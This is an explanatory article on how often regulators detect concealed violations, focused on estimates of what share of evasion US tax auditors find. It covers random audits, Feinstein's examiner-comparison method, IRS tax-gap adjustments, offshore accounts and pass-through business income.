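# How Often Regulators Detect Hidden Violations in Complex Technical Systems

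## What is a detection rate, and why do enforcement records not show it?

The detection rate is the share of all violations of a given kind that a regulator or anyone else finds within a stated period. The records of tax, competition and environmental authorities show how many inspections they made and how many violators they caught. They do not show how many violators the authorities missed, because violators have good reason to hide what they do, and a violation that nobody finds produces no file. Researchers have tried to estimate detection rates for violations such as tax evasion, accounting fraud and price-fixing, and their estimates tend to be low. Ormosi (2011), in *A tip of the iceberg?*, concluded that fewer than one in five price-fixing cartels in the European Union are detected.

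AI developers run many of the evaluations that test what their models can do and how well the safeguards work, and regulators and the public depend largely on the developers' own accounts of the results. A developer could omit a bad result without leaving a visible gap in the public record, so people who write rules for AI now have to ask how likely a regulator is to detect the omission.

### The parts of a detection rate

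Prevalence is the share of regulated firms or people who are in violation, whether or not anyone catches them. Coverage is the share of violators that the regulator inspects in a stated period. The find rate on inspection is the share of the violations present at an inspection that the inspection finds. If each violator has one violation, and inspections are the only way violations come to light, then:

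violations caught = violators × coverage × find rate on inspection

Suppose 100 of 1,000 firms violate a rule. Each year the regulator inspects 20% of all firms, chosen at random, and an inspection finds half of the violations present. On average, inspectors visit 20 of the 100 violators and catch 10, so the detection rate is 10% a year. This is the share of firms inspected (20%) multiplied by the share of violations an inspection finds (50%). If whistleblowers, journalists or competitors expose other violators, the detection rate is higher.

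A detection rate should specify what it counts, such as violators or dollars, as well as the period it covers. An auditor who finds half the money hidden on every tax return has a detection rate of 100% if the rate counts evaders and 50% if it counts dollars.

They also need a definition of a violation, which honest mistakes make harder to write. Auditors of US listed companies follow the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board's (PCAOB) *AS 2401*, which separates fraud from error mainly by whether the act behind the misstatement was intentional. Concealment is narrower than intent, because it requires deliberate steps to make a violation harder to find, and a firm can knowingly break a rule without taking any. A bookkeeper's mistake is usually in the ledger, where an inspector will look, but someone concealing a violation puts it where they expect the inspector not to look.

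Most data sets mix errors with concealed violations. Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues (2025), in *Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution*, use "evasion" for both intentional and unintentional underpayment and do not try to separate them. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, could not establish intent because the companies they studied settled before a final verdict. Errors are probably easier to find than concealed violations, and if so, a find rate measured on both together overstates the find rate for concealed violations.

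### Why a count of cases is not enough

In the example, the regulator's annual report would list 200 inspections and 10 violators, so 5% of the inspected firms failed. The true prevalence is 10%, because the inspectors also visited 10 violators that passed and were recorded as compliant. Feinstein (1991), in *An Econometric Analysis of Income Tax Evasion and Its Detection*, called this the problem of nondetection, in which some evaders look honest and others look as if they cheated less than they did.

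The same report could come from very different worlds. With 200 firms inspected by lot each year, all of these produce 10 cases:

| Violators among 1,000 firms | Find rate on inspection | Caught per year | Detection rate per year | Missed that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100% | 10 | 20% | 40 |
| 100 | 50% | 10 | 10% | 90 |
| 200 | 25% | 10 | 5% | 190 |
| 500 | 10% | 10 | 2% | 490 |

More data of the same kind would not help. Gadrich and Katriel (2017), in *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection*, study the equivalent problem in factory quality control, where an inspector counts defects but misses some. In their model, the distribution of the counts depends only on the defect rate multiplied by the inspector's chance of finding each defect. An inspector could check a million items and estimate that product very precisely, but still could not tell whether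 defects are rare and easy to see or common and hard to see.

Dyck and colleagues write the same relation as a probability. The chance that a firm commits fraud equals the chance that it commits fraud and gets caught, divided by the chance that a fraudulent firm gets caught. In the example, 1% of all firms divided by a detection rate of 10% gives a true prevalence of 10%. Enforcement records supply the 1%, but the detection rate has to come from another source, and nearly all the difficulty of the subject lies in finding one.

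Coverage can also be uncertain, because a regulator knows what share of firms it inspected but not what share of violators. The two shares can be assumed equal only if the regulator chose firms at random, and most regulators try to pick suspicious cases. If the 200 inspections had reached 40 of the 100 violators instead of 20 and still caught only 10, the find rate would be 25% instead of 50%, but the published totals would be the same.

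The number of violators also depends on how strict monitoring is, because firms respond to the risk of getting caught. This makes the number caught even harder to interpret. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* (Buechel and Muehlheusser, 2014) models an authority that sees only the number of offenders caught. That number can be the same whether strict monitoring leaves few offenders and catches most of them (the black sheep) or lax monitoring leaves many and catches a few (the scapegoats). An inspector whose pay depends only on that number will then choose lax monitoring, because it takes less effort.

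Trends have the same defect. Ormosi points out that a rise in cartel cases may mean that the authority has become better at finding cartels, that firms fear it less and form more of them, or both. A change in how inspectors work can also produce a trend. Florida gave its restaurant inspectors a handheld device that reminded them of 1,000 potential violations to check for, and Jin and Lee (2014), in *Inspection Technology, Detection, and Compliance*, found that this led to substantial differences in inspection outcomes. The inspection totals were therefore not a reliable measure of how clean the kitchens were.

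### What happens when the regulator keeps inspecting

How bad a 10% annual detection rate is depends on why inspections miss violations, because the reason affects whether a violator who escapes this year is likely to be caught next year.

Suppose the same 100 firms stay in violation for five years unless the regulator catches them, and that misses are pure chance, so an inspector who misses a violation one year may find it the next. Each violator then has a 10% chance of being caught each year, independent of earlier years. After five years, 0.9⁵, or 59%, of the firms remain undetected, and the regulator has caught 41%.

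Now suppose instead that an inspection always finds one kind of violation and never finds another, and that each kind makes up half of the total. The find rate is still 50% and the first year still brings 10 cases. But each findable violation now has a 20% chance of detection each year, so after five years the regulator has caught 67% of the findable half, which is 34% of the total.

| Years of inspection | Caught if misses are chance | Caught if the method has a blind spot |
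|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 41% | 34% |
| 10 | 65% | 45% |
| 20 | 88% | 49% |

If inspectors have a blind spot that hides half of all violators, the regulator can never catch more than 50% of them, even with more inspectors. Visiting every firm every year would catch that 50% in the first year and nobody afterwards. If inspectors instead missed half of violators by chance on each visit, the same schedule would catch 97% in five years.

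Under the blind spot, new cases fall from 10 in the first year to about 4 in the fifth, which looks like improving compliance even though 66 of the original 100 firms carry on as before. It would be nearly impossible to tell the two situations apart from five annual totals, because the difference between 41 and 34 cases is little more than chance would produce.

Real inspections presumably fall between these extremes. Deliberate concealment pushes them towards the blind spot, because a violator who knows the inspection routine can hide the violation so that the routine misses it every time. Ormosi argues that some firms in cartels are probably never caught, for example because they are better than others at evasion. A regulator gains more against such violators by using a different kind of inspection than by repeating the old one.

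### Why the rate matters for deterrence

The detection rate also determines how large a fine has to be. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, a reprint of an article from 1968, treated offending as an ordinary choice: people offend if they expect to do better by it than by using their time and money in other ways. For someone who cares only about average outcomes, this becomes a short rule, which Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, write as g > pf. A person offends when the gain g exceeds the probability of detection p times the fine f. To remove the profit, then, the fine must be at least the gain divided by the chance of being caught:

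f ≥ g / p

If the chance of detection, p, is 10%, a violation worth $1 million to the offender calls for a fine of at least $10 million. The "fine" here means everything the offender pays after detection, including repayment of the gain. Polinsky and Shavell recommend dividing the harm by p, rather than the gain, so that people offend only when their gain exceeds the harm they cause. Because both methods divide by p, a small error in a small p changes the fine a great deal.

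The standard model of tax evasion, published by Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo in 1972, has the same structure. In *An Evasive Topic*, Sandmo restates it: a taxpayer will hide some income whenever the tax rate exceeds the chance of detection times the penalty rate. If the penalty rate is twice the tax rate, hiding $100 of income at a 30% tax saves $30 and risks a payment of $60, so evasion pays whenever the chance of detection is below one half. Realistic audit frequencies are well below 10%. Critics doubted the model because it implies that almost everyone should evade at those frequencies. Sandmo answers that employers report wages directly to the tax office, which makes detection of hidden wages nearly certain, and that people are deterred by the chance of detection they perceive, which may be much higher than the real one. He also allows for conscience and the shame of exposure.

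Peru's competition authority, INDECOPI, sets cartel fines by dividing the illegal gain by a probability of detection. Its early decisions under this approach used probabilities from 30% to 100%, and a 2021 decree narrowed the range to between 26% and 54%. Galano and García Oré (2026), in *Probability of Cartel Detection*, found no empirical basis for these numbers and estimated the chance of detection at 18% to 31% a year, with a midpoint of 25%. For a gain of $1 million, a probability of 54% gives a fine of $1.85 million, while a probability of 25% gives $4 million. If the true chance is 25%, a cartel facing the smaller fine keeps more than half of its gain on average. This comparison is rough because a cartel that lasts several years faces the risk of detection each year.

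Larger fines can deter only up to a point. When p is low, the necessary fine may exceed what the offender has, and Polinsky and Shavell note that even the largest possible fine then deters too little. Detection also has to lead to a penalty. Becker defined p as the share of offences that end in conviction, and if only half of detected cases end that way, the necessary fine doubles. Concealment is the harder problem. Guyton and colleagues extend the 1972 model by letting taxpayers pay a fixed cost to lower their chance of detection, and those with enough at stake find it worth paying. No fine deters a firm that knows its violation lies in the blind spot, because its p is zero.

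### How researchers estimate what nobody found

Since the records do not contain p, researchers need some outside source of variation or knowledge. The main approaches are these:

- A tax authority can audit people chosen by lot and project the results to the whole population, as the US Internal Revenue Service does in the random audits that Guyton and colleagues examined, although anything the auditors miss is missing from the projection too.
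- Detection controlled estimation, the method that Feinstein applied to tax audits, infers missed violations from differences in how much individual inspectors find.
- A sudden rise in scrutiny can expose old violations, which is how Dyck and colleagues used the collapse of the audit firm Arthur Andersen, whose former clients came under suspicion all at once.
- Capture-recapture, which ecologists use to count animals by marking a first catch and seeing how many marked ones turn up in a second, also works on firms that authorities catch repeatedly.
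- The lifespan of known cartels gives a rough annual rate, so that an average of four years implies a chance of about one in four that a cartel ends in any given year.
- Statistical models can look for patterns in company accounts that suggest manipulation, and surveys can ask insiders how common it is.

Several of these methods use detected violations to draw conclusions about hidden ones, but violations in a blind spot are never detected. Ormosi therefore describes the estimated detection rate as an upper bound, as do Galano and García Oré. Dyck and colleagues do the same because even intense scrutiny may miss some fraud. Tests with planted violations avoid this problem because the testers know how many they planted.

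## What share of evasion do tax auditors find on the returns they examine?

US tax examiners find roughly half of the unreported money on the individual returns they examine, according to the main statistical estimates. These estimates come from audits of randomly chosen returns by the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority. The rate is a share of dollars rather than of evaders, and it covers only the returns the IRS examines, which are a small share of the total.

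### Random audits and the study of 1976

The random audits began with returns for tax year 1963, under the Taxpayer Compliance Measurement Program. Bloomquist, Plumley and Toder write in *Tax Noncompliance in the United States* that the IRS started them because it wanted a formula for spotting returns that were likely to understate tax, and an estimate of what became known as the tax gap, the difference between the tax people owe and the tax they pay on time. The IRS suspended the program in 1991 because of the burden on honest taxpayers, and resumed random audits with tax year 2001 under the name National Research Program.

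A national figure projected from these audits leaves out whatever the examiners miss, and the IRS used a 1976 study to gauge how much that is. Employers, banks and others send the IRS documents that record what they paid each taxpayer. The examiners in this study worked without those documents, and the IRS later compared the documents with the audit results. For every $1.00 of unreported income in the documents that the examiners found, they missed another $2.28. The total was 3.28 times the amount they found, so they found about 30% of it.

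The IRS then began to scale up what its examiners found. Feinstein reports that it used a different multiplier for each kind of income or deduction, from 1.0 (examiners find everything) to 3.28. The 1976 study is unusually strong evidence about documented income, because the IRS had an independent record of the correct amounts. It had no such record for undocumented income. Applying the same multiplier there means assuming that examiners miss a plumber's cash takings about as often as they miss bank interest when they have no bank statement, but they could easily miss the cash more often.

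### Feinstein's two equations

Feinstein's 1991 article relied on the fact that some examiners find much more evasion than others, and used no documents. His data were random audits of 2,267 returns for 1982 and 3,050 for 1985, all from four districts chosen to represent the country. The IRS database did not include the examiners' names, so they had to be copied by hand from the original checksheets. Among examiners with at least 15 cases, the share of returns on which they found any underreporting ranged from 25% to more than 90%.

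Some of that spread could be luck, or a caseload with more honest people in it. To separate the examiner from the taxpayer, Feinstein wrote one equation for each. The evasion equation gives the income that a filer leaves out:

unreported income = β₁X₁ + ε₁, or zero if this sum is negative

X₁ is what the IRS knows about the filer, such as income, tax rate, age, marital status and whether the person runs a business or a farm. The weights β₁ measure how much each of these matters. The term ε₁ is a random amount, drawn from a bell curve, that represents everything the IRS does not know, since two people with the same X₁ may behave differently.

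The detection equation gives the fraction of the unreported income that the examiner finds:

fraction found = β₂X₂ + ε₂, but never less than 0 or more than 1

X₂ includes the examiner's grade and the number of extra forms on the return. Each examiner with 15 or more cases (43 in each year) also has a personal detection level, which raises or lowers the fraction on every return that examiner handles. The random term ε₂ allows the same examiner to do better on some returns than on others. If the sum is 0.3, the examiner finds 30% of the evasion, and if it is 1.5, the examiner finds all of it. Earlier models of this type allowed only full detection or none.

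The data show only the dollars auditors found, which equal the dollars evaded times the share detected, and nobody observes either of those directly. Feinstein therefore estimated the weights by maximum likelihood, a standard method that finds the values under which the full set of audit results is most probable.

The important step is how the calculation treats a return on which the examiner found nothing. Such a return could belong to an honest filer or to an evader whom the examiner missed, so Feinstein added the two chances:

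P(nothing found) = P(no evasion) + P(evasion) × P(examiner finds none of it)

Suppose a certain kind of filer has a 60% chance of evading. A good examiner finds no evasion on 10% of evaders' returns, and a poor one finds none on 50%. The good examiner will find nothing on 46% of all these filers' returns (40% from honest filers plus 6% from evaders), so about one in eight of the clean results will belong to an evader. The poor examiner will find nothing on 70% (40% plus 30%), and more than two in five of the clean results will belong to an evader. A clean result from the poor examiner is therefore much weaker evidence of honesty.

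When an examiner found some evasion, say $1,000, the calculation also covers the possibility that there was more. The examiner may have found all of a hidden $1,000, half of a hidden $2,000, or a quarter of a hidden $4,000. Feinstein weighted every such possibility by its likelihood, given the filer and the examiner, and added them up.

### An example with two examiners

Suppose examiners A and B each audit 100 returns drawn at random from the same town, with similar incomes and types of work. A finds an average of $1,000 of unreported income per return, and B finds $600, or 60% as much. B must have missed income that A would have found, unless A happened to draw the worse evaders.

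How much the two of them missed together depends on how good A is:

| A's find rate | True average per return | B's find rate | Find rate of both together | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1,000 | 60% | 80% | 1.25 |
| 80% | $1,250 | 48% | 64% | 1.56 |
| 50% | $2,000 | 30% | 40% | 2.50 |

Comparing examiners gives the ratio of their detection rates but not the level. Feinstein got the level from his assumptions about the shape of the two random terms, and he warned that this part of the method is less secure. He gave an example of a slightly different pair of equations from which one could estimate only the average rate of evasion multiplied by the average rate of detection, not either rate alone. A plain count of cases has the same limitation. He had shown in earlier work that no other standard form fails so completely, but a method that comes close to failing can still give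 unreliable levels.

He also described the method more intuitively, as in effect picking out the best examiners in the data, assigning them the highest detection rates, and measuring everyone else against them. The estimated rate for the best examiners ranged from about 75% to over 90%, depending on the version of the model.

### What Feinstein found

The average examiner detected about 50% of unreported income in both years. Examiners usually found part of the evasion on an evader's return, and rarely all or none of it. The data strongly rejected the hypothesis that all examiners find everything, and differences in detection explained at least as much of the variation in audit results as differences between filers did.

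To extend the sample results to the whole country, Feinstein used a multiplier, calculated by dividing 1 by the average detection rate. It was 1.94 (±0.42) for 1982 and 1.96 (±0.49) for 1985, which means that examiners missed almost a dollar for each dollar they found. The text of the article describes the ± figures as 90% confidence intervals, but the table of results labels them standard errors. The 90% range for the 1982 detection rate is about 42% to 66% if they are confidence intervals, and about 38% to 80% if they are standard errors.

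The total came out very close to the official one. Feinstein put the 1982 tax gap for people who filed returns at $47 billion, and the IRS, with multipliers that came mostly from the 1976 study, had put it at $46.2 billion. He thought this agreement between two very different methods should substantially raise confidence in both. It does support "about half" as an average over all kinds of underreporting. (The multiplier of 3.28 is not in conflict with it, because the IRS applied that figure to some kinds of income only.)

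Some of the more detailed results are harder to believe. Senior examiners were estimated to find 37% of evasion in 1982, compared with 50% for ordinary examiners, but 52% in 1985, compared with 34%. Feinstein suggested that senior staff had improved relative to the others, but such a large reversal in three years looks more like instability in the estimates. The model also implied that examiners find overstated deductions slightly less often than unreported income. Tax officials believe the opposite, since a deduction leaves a paper trail. If examiners catch every false deduction, the 1982 multiplier barely changes, to 2.01, but the 1985 multiplier rises to 2.77, meaning that examiners found 36% of evasion.

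Part of the spread between examiners also reflected how much the filers were hiding. Feinstein found a strong tendency for examiners to detect a larger fraction of the evasion on the returns of worse evaders, possibly because something on the return looked suspicious and the examiner tried harder. When he allowed for this, the examiners' rates ranged only from 40% to 70%. That is still a wide range, and he concluded that better training or hiring might substantially raise the revenue from audits.

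### How the IRS uses the method now

The IRS has since adopted detection controlled estimation, the family of methods that includes Feinstein's model, for its official figures on individual underreporting. From its random audits, the IRS estimates what a hypothetical "best" examiner would have found for each type of income, then adds the difference to what the actual examiner found. The main outside review of how the IRS uses the method is *Tax Gap* (2024), by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress.

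For tax years 2014 to 2016, this raised the estimate of tax lost to individual underreporting from $145 billion a year to $278 billion. Dividing the smaller number by the larger gives an implied find rate of 52%. For sole proprietors, meaning people who run an unincorporated business alone, the estimate went from $34 billion to $80 billion, an implied find rate of about 43%. These are shares of the tax due on unreported amounts, whereas Feinstein's are shares of the income itself. GAO gives the same pair of figures for each item on the tax return, and the rates they imply differ enormously:

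| Item on the return | Found by examiners ($ billion a year) | After adjustment ($ billion a year) | Implied find rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All individual underreporting | 145 | 278 | 52% |
| Deductions | 20 | 22 | 91% |
| Earned income tax credit | 24 | 28 | 86% |
| Pensions and annuities | 4 | 7 | 57% |
| Sole proprietor income | 34 | 80 | 43% |
| Rents and royalties | 6 | 21 | 29% |
| Capital gains | 4 | 18 | 22% |

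The smaller amounts are rounded to whole billions, so their rates are approximate. The average rate is 52%, but examiners seem to find nearly everything in claims that the taxpayer has to support and less than half in several kinds of income. The high rates at the top of the table may partly reflect an assumption, though. The IRS describes its adjustment as one for unreported income, so it would barely change the figures for deductions and credits, however much examiners missed there. Feinstein's own estimates of the rates for deductions were much lower.

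The size of the adjustment has also varied. According to the IRS's *Tax Gap Projections Methodology* (2024), final estimates are two to four times the size of those based only on what examiners found, which implies find rates of 25% to 50%. GAO notes that the relative adjustment was larger in at least one earlier estimate than in the one for 2014 to 2016. This variation could reflect real changes in examiners' skill, but changes in the statistics seem at least as likely.

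None of these rates is specific to concealed evasion. In the random audits for 2014 and 2015, 65% of people with sole proprietor income had reported too little of it, by an average of about $13,500, and 7.5% had reported too much, by an average of about $3,500. Hardly anyone overreports income on purpose, so some of the underreporting was presumably also by mistake. The IRS does not have the data to separate mistakes from deliberate evasion. GAO's *Tax Fraud* (2026) used simulations to estimate wilful evasion, including in the shadow economy, at $116 billion to $304 billion a year. The find rate for deliberate evasion is probably below 52%, but nobody has measured how far below.

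### How far to trust the estimate

The method compares examiners with each other, so it cannot count evasion that all of them miss. In the example, if neither A nor B ever asks about a foreign bank account, the comparison leaves out the money in it, and both may still be rated highly. Of the evasion that every examiner might miss, the IRS worries most about hidden offshore accounts and income that passes through partnerships.

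An IRS pilot suggests that the official estimate of undetected evasion misses some evasion by the very wealthy. Two groups of examiners independently reviewed a sample of returns with more than $30 million of income. One group came from the division that conducts the random audits, and the other from a specialist unit for the very wealthy. According to GAO, the specialists generally identified different potential problems. If the regular examiners usually miss those problems, even the best of them does, and the estimate leaves out the resulting evasion.

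Overzealous examiners, by contrast, make the estimate too high. Suppose A finds $1,000 per return, but $200 of that is wrong because A disallows expenses that the law permits. The correct amount is $800, but with A as the standard, the method will put true evasion at $1,000 or more and count money that was never owed as evasion that B missed. Feinstein assumed that examiners make no such errors, which he said agreed with IRS "folklore", and the IRS still assumes this. Yet the IRS acknowledges that the final bill after appeals and court cases can be lower than the examiner recommended, particularly for large corporations and people with high incomes. IRS officials told GAO that they do not know whether the method's estimates are too high or too low.

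Another weakness is that the method assumes bell curves. Feinstein found that his evasion equation did not fit the data well, most likely because a few people evade very large amounts. The IRS has a related concern that its current version of the method will underestimate what the rich conceal if evasion and detection both become more variable as income rises.

IRS officials told GAO that they cannot send a second examiner to the same return to see what the first one missed, because the IRS cannot audit the same taxpayer twice. Feinstein had proposed identifying a few outstanding examiners by other means and assigning them a set of reference cases to establish the level of detection. GAO asked for something more modest, such as an analysis of whether experience or pay grade explains why some examiners find more. GAO also found that officials in the division that conducts the audits had not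 heard of detection controlled estimation. The IRS estimated that its examiners miss nearly half of the money, but it did not tell the people who train them where they seem to miss it.

The IRS now audits fewer returns at random. It examined about 45,000 for tax year 2001 and between 12,500 and 14,200 a year from 2006 to 2015. The sample fell to 3,400 for 2016 and has mostly been about 4,000 since, with only 1,500 for 2020. A smaller sample weakens estimates of detection more than it would weaken a simple average, because the IRS can estimate an examiner's personal detection level only if that examiner has about 15 returns with the same type of income. Feinstein had 3,050 returns from four districts for 1985, and the examiners with enough cases handled only 40% of the weighted caseload. When 4,000 returns are spread over the whole country, far fewer examiners have enough cases.

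The IRS also changed how it picks the returns. For tax year 2021, it drew 1,500 returns at random, with every return having some chance of selection, and used machine learning to choose another 2,500 that were likely to produce a large change in tax. It may fill the gaps with results from its ordinary audits. Those audits target suspicious returns, so the IRS would have to correct for the selection bias that random audits were meant to avoid.

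### The latest official estimates

The most recent official estimate, IRS (2024), projected a gross tax gap of $696 billion for tax year 2022. About $90 billion of that will eventually come in through late payments and enforcement, leaving a net gap of $606 billion. The IRS had no audit results for 2022, so it used compliance rates from 2014 to 2016, including the adjustment for undetected income. For individual taxpayers, it assumed that the rate for each line of the tax return had not changed. The projection therefore would not reflect any later increase in evasion or decline in what examiners find.

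The next update, for tax year 2023, was due in the autumn of 2025. In September 2026, *IRS delays release of latest Tax Gap amount* (Bell, 2026) relayed a New York Times report that the Trump administration had held it up. Frank Bisignano, the IRS's chief executive, had told Congress that he was reviewing the data and methods to determine how much of the gap was "addressable". Barry Johnson, who led the IRS research division when it produced the 2022 projection, accepts in *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts* that a review may be justified. He argues that it should not delay the scheduled figures, which would provide a baseline for judging the effect of recent staff cuts. As of November 17, 2026, there was still no release date, according to EconoTimes' *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Update Leaves $606 Billion Estimate as Latest*, which relayed a complaint by the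 economist Paul Krugman.

In July 2025 the IRS told GAO that it was working with an outside group on a new method of estimating undetected underreporting, to replace the current one. It had shown the work to a panel of experts and planned to use it in a tax gap publication due in the summer of 2026. Neither the method nor the publication appears to have come out, so the latest official evidence on what examiners miss still comes from audits of returns that are about ten years old.

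## Why do ordinary tax audits miss offshore accounts and business income?

An ordinary audit checks a person's own tax return and records, but evidence of offshore or business evasion is usually in the records of a foreign bank or of a company that files a separate return. The main measurements come from Guyton and colleagues, two of whom work at the IRS. The December 2025 version of their paper pools random audits of 105,167 taxpayers for tax years 2006 to 2013, including 12,003 people in the top 1% by income.

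Examiners found that people had failed to report 4.0% of their true income, which here means the income on the return plus whatever the examiner added. The rate was between 4% and 5% for most of the population, but it dropped sharply among the very rich, to 0.6% for the top 0.01% of earners. Either the richest Americans were far more honest than everyone else, or they hid income that the examiners missed.

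### A check against targeted audits

Between 2007 and 2013 the IRS's targeted audits of suspicious returns covered 17% of the top 0.01% each year, and examiners recommended an extra $967 million a year in tax from them. Even if the other 83% had paid every dollar they owed, the group as a whole would have evaded at least 1.2% of its tax. The random audits, which represent the entire group, put the figure below 0.05%. So audits of about one-sixth of these people turned up more than 20 times as much evasion as the random audits implied for all of them. (These are shares of tax, and they rank people by reported income, so they are not comparable with the 0.6%.)

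The top 0.01% is a small group, so the gap between the two estimates may not be statistically significant, but Guyton and colleagues argue that it does not need to be. If the targeted audits had caught half of the group's evasion, the random audits should have implied twice the targeted amount, and the data rule that out with high confidence. Catching even half would be remarkable at 17% coverage.

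A more serious concern is that $967 million is what examiners recommended before any appeal. Taxpayers in this group contest around 60% of the recommended dollars. Even if they won every dispute, the remaining amount would equal about 0.5% of their tax, still ten times the random-audit estimate.

### What the IRS learns from third parties

Employers, banks and others send the tax authority records of people's income. This third-party information covers less of the income of the richest people, which is the main reason to expect them to evade more.

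Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011) studied the effect of third-party reporting in a Danish tax audit experiment, published as *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*. Guyton and colleagues cite it among the evidence that people seldom evade tax on income that a third party reports, and that evasion is closely related to how much third-party information exists. This pattern suggests that people comply more because they are unable to cheat than because they are unwilling to, since third-party reporting should matter much less if honesty alone explained compliance.

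The American figures show the same gradient. These are IRS estimates for tax years 2008 to 2010, as a share of each type of income:

| What the IRS receives | Examples | Share misreported |
|---|---|---|
| Full reports, with tax withheld | Wages | 1% |
| Full reports | Interest, dividends | 7% |
| Some reports | Partnerships, capital gains | 19% |
| Little or nothing | Sole proprietors, rents, farms | 63% |

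People who dislike paying tax may prefer to work for themselves, which may explain some of this contrast, but it is unlikely to explain a gap as wide as 1% to 63%.

Wages and pensions make up about 90% of the income of the bottom 99%. In the top 0.01%, about two-thirds of income comes from private businesses, capital gains and miscellaneous sources, for which the IRS has much less information to check the return against. The random audits nevertheless found that the rate of under-reporting fell as income rose, when one would expect it to rise.

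### The test with hidden offshore accounts

Foreign banks did not routinely report Americans' accounts to the IRS before 2014. Since the 1970s, Americans with more than $10,000 abroad have had to report it themselves by filing a Foreign Bank Account Report, but many did not. US Senate investigators found that Americans had not declared about 90% of the wealth they held at UBS in Switzerland. In 178 prosecutions from 2009 to 2021, at least 78% of the defendants had held the money through a shell company, trust or similar structure, and at least 35% had used several.

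In 2008 the US government began a crackdown, taking legal action against foreign banks, which handed over client records. From 2009 it also let people come forward, pay penalties and avoid criminal prosecution, and tens of thousands did. Others began filing the account report for the first time. Earlier research had shown that most of these new filers with accounts in tax havens had been evading tax on them.

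This gave Guyton and colleagues lists of people who had probably been hiding money. The IRS had already audited some of them at random, so the researchers could check whether the examiners had noticed any hidden money.

| Who later disclosed an account | Audited at random beforehand | Flagged by the examiner | Highest possible share flagged | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-time filers with a US address and a tax-haven account | 41 | Fewer than 5 | 10% | 21% |
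| All first-time filers | 187 | Fewer than 5 | 2% | 5% |
| Members of the disclosure programme | 98 | Fewer than 5 | 4% | 9% |

"Fewer than 5" means four at most, so the fourth column divides four by the number audited. The last column allows for luck in small samples. For example, if the examiners' true find rate had been above 21%, they would have flagged four or fewer of the 41 people less than 5% of the time. Adding the groups together would probably count some people twice. The percentages are shares of people, not of money.

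The 2% figure is the least reliable because examiners did not specifically check account reports before tax year 2009. The groups of 41 and 98 include only people audited after these checks began, but some of the 187 may have been audited without them.

The lists also leave out anyone whom a random audit had already caught, since those people had no secret account left to disclose. This could badly distort the result. If examiners audited 100 owners of hidden accounts and caught 50, those 50 would never appear on a later list, and the other 50 would make it look as if the examiners had caught nobody. The upper limits in the table do not allow for this.

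The researchers therefore made a second comparison, using everyone in the random audits. Examiners flagged an extremely small share of taxpayers for a hidden account at every income level, yet nearly 7% of all taxpayers in the top 0.01% later appeared on the disclosure lists. If examiners had been catching a large part of these owners, they would have flagged a similar share of taxpayers near the top. This comparison avoids the problem of the missing people, so I would put more weight on it than on the three small groups.

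The people on the lists had also chosen to come forward. The first-time filers with haven accounts disclosed $124 billion, roughly 12% of what Americans were hiding in tax havens in 2007. The owners who did not come forward may well have been harder to find.

One of the IRS's most effective tools in the crackdown on offshore accounts was the "John Doe" summons, which demands records on customers whose names the IRS does not yet know. To use one, the IRS must attest that the evasion is widespread and that it has no other way to detect it. Since 2014, the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act has required foreign banks to report American customers' accounts, and researchers have used those reports to count about $2 trillion of American wealth in tax havens. In both cases the information came from the banks, and even a skilled auditor could not have found it in the owner's return.

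### Why an audit of the owner seldom reaches the business

Many American businesses pay no corporate income tax. Partnerships and S corporations (companies that choose this treatment) pass their profits through to the owners, who pay tax on them. The business files its own return and gives each owner a form, Schedule K-1, showing that owner's share of the profit.

Suppose a company earns $1 million and deducts $200,000 of its sole owner's private expenses. The company's return, the K-1, and the owner's return all show a profit of $800,000, so an examiner who compares the owner's return with the K-1 will find no discrepancy. The examiner has to examine the company's books to find the missing $200,000.

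A business's owner often controls what goes on its K-1, even though the form looks like third-party information. In 2017, 66% of S corporations had a single shareholder.

In the random audits, examiners looked at the business itself for fewer than 5% of partnership and S corporation owners, usually when it was small and simple. They found that 4.6% of partnership and S corporation income was unreported, compared with 37% of sole proprietors' income, which they examined directly.

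The IRS once audited 4,515 randomly selected S corporation returns for 2003 and 2004. Examiners found that the companies had left out 19.5% of their true net income. Overstated deductions accounted for 69% of the missing amount and understated sales for 26%.

The two studies together give a rough detection rate. About 58% of the business evasion found in the owners' audits came from cases where the examiner had also examined the company's books, and 58% of 4.6% is 2.7% of business income. If companies were leaving out about 20%, the owners' audits found around one dollar in seven of the income unreported at the company level. This calculation combines different years and assumes that partnerships resemble S corporations. The last random audits of partnerships, in 1982, found 26% unreported.

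Even the company audits probably missed a lot. Examiners found only about 5% of income unreported at large S corporations whose owners were in the top 0.1%, compared with about 15% at most other large ones. But wealthy owners of large S corporations were also the most likely to use micro-captive insurance. In the abusive form, an owner pays "premiums" to an offshore insurer the owner also controls, and deducts them from US profits. When the IRS required participants to identify themselves, 12,874 S corporation owners did so, and an internal review judged most of the filings abusive. Guyton and colleagues take this as a sign that the 5% figure is low partly because examiners missed unreported income.

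The audit rate for partnerships and S corporations also fell by more than 80% between 2011 and 2019, to about 0.05% a year.

### When concealment is worth paying for

Guyton and colleagues explain the concentration of hidden evasion at the top with their extension of the 1972 model of tax evasion. The fixed cost of concealment might pay for an offshore company or a complicated partnership. The taxpayer compares the best result with and without this purchase, where each result is worth:

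(1 − p) × u(after-tax income + tax saved − cost) + p × u(after-tax income − penalty − cost)

Here u is the value the person places on a given amount of money, and p is the chance of detection, which falls if the person pays the cost. The chance of detection equals the chance of an audit times the find rate, which earlier work had generally assumed to be one.

For a simple example, ignore aversion to risk. Suppose the tax rate is 30% and anyone caught pays the tax plus a penalty of the same size. An audit always finds plain evasion, but finds only a tenth of cases behind an offshore structure, which costs $20,000. The structure is worth buying if it lowers the expected payment by more than that:

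| Income hidden | Payment if caught | Expected saving at a 1% audit rate | Expected saving at a 17% audit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | $12,000 | $108 | $1,836 |
| $2 million | $1.2 million | $10,800 | $183,600 |
| $20 million | $12 million | $108,000 | $1,836,000 |

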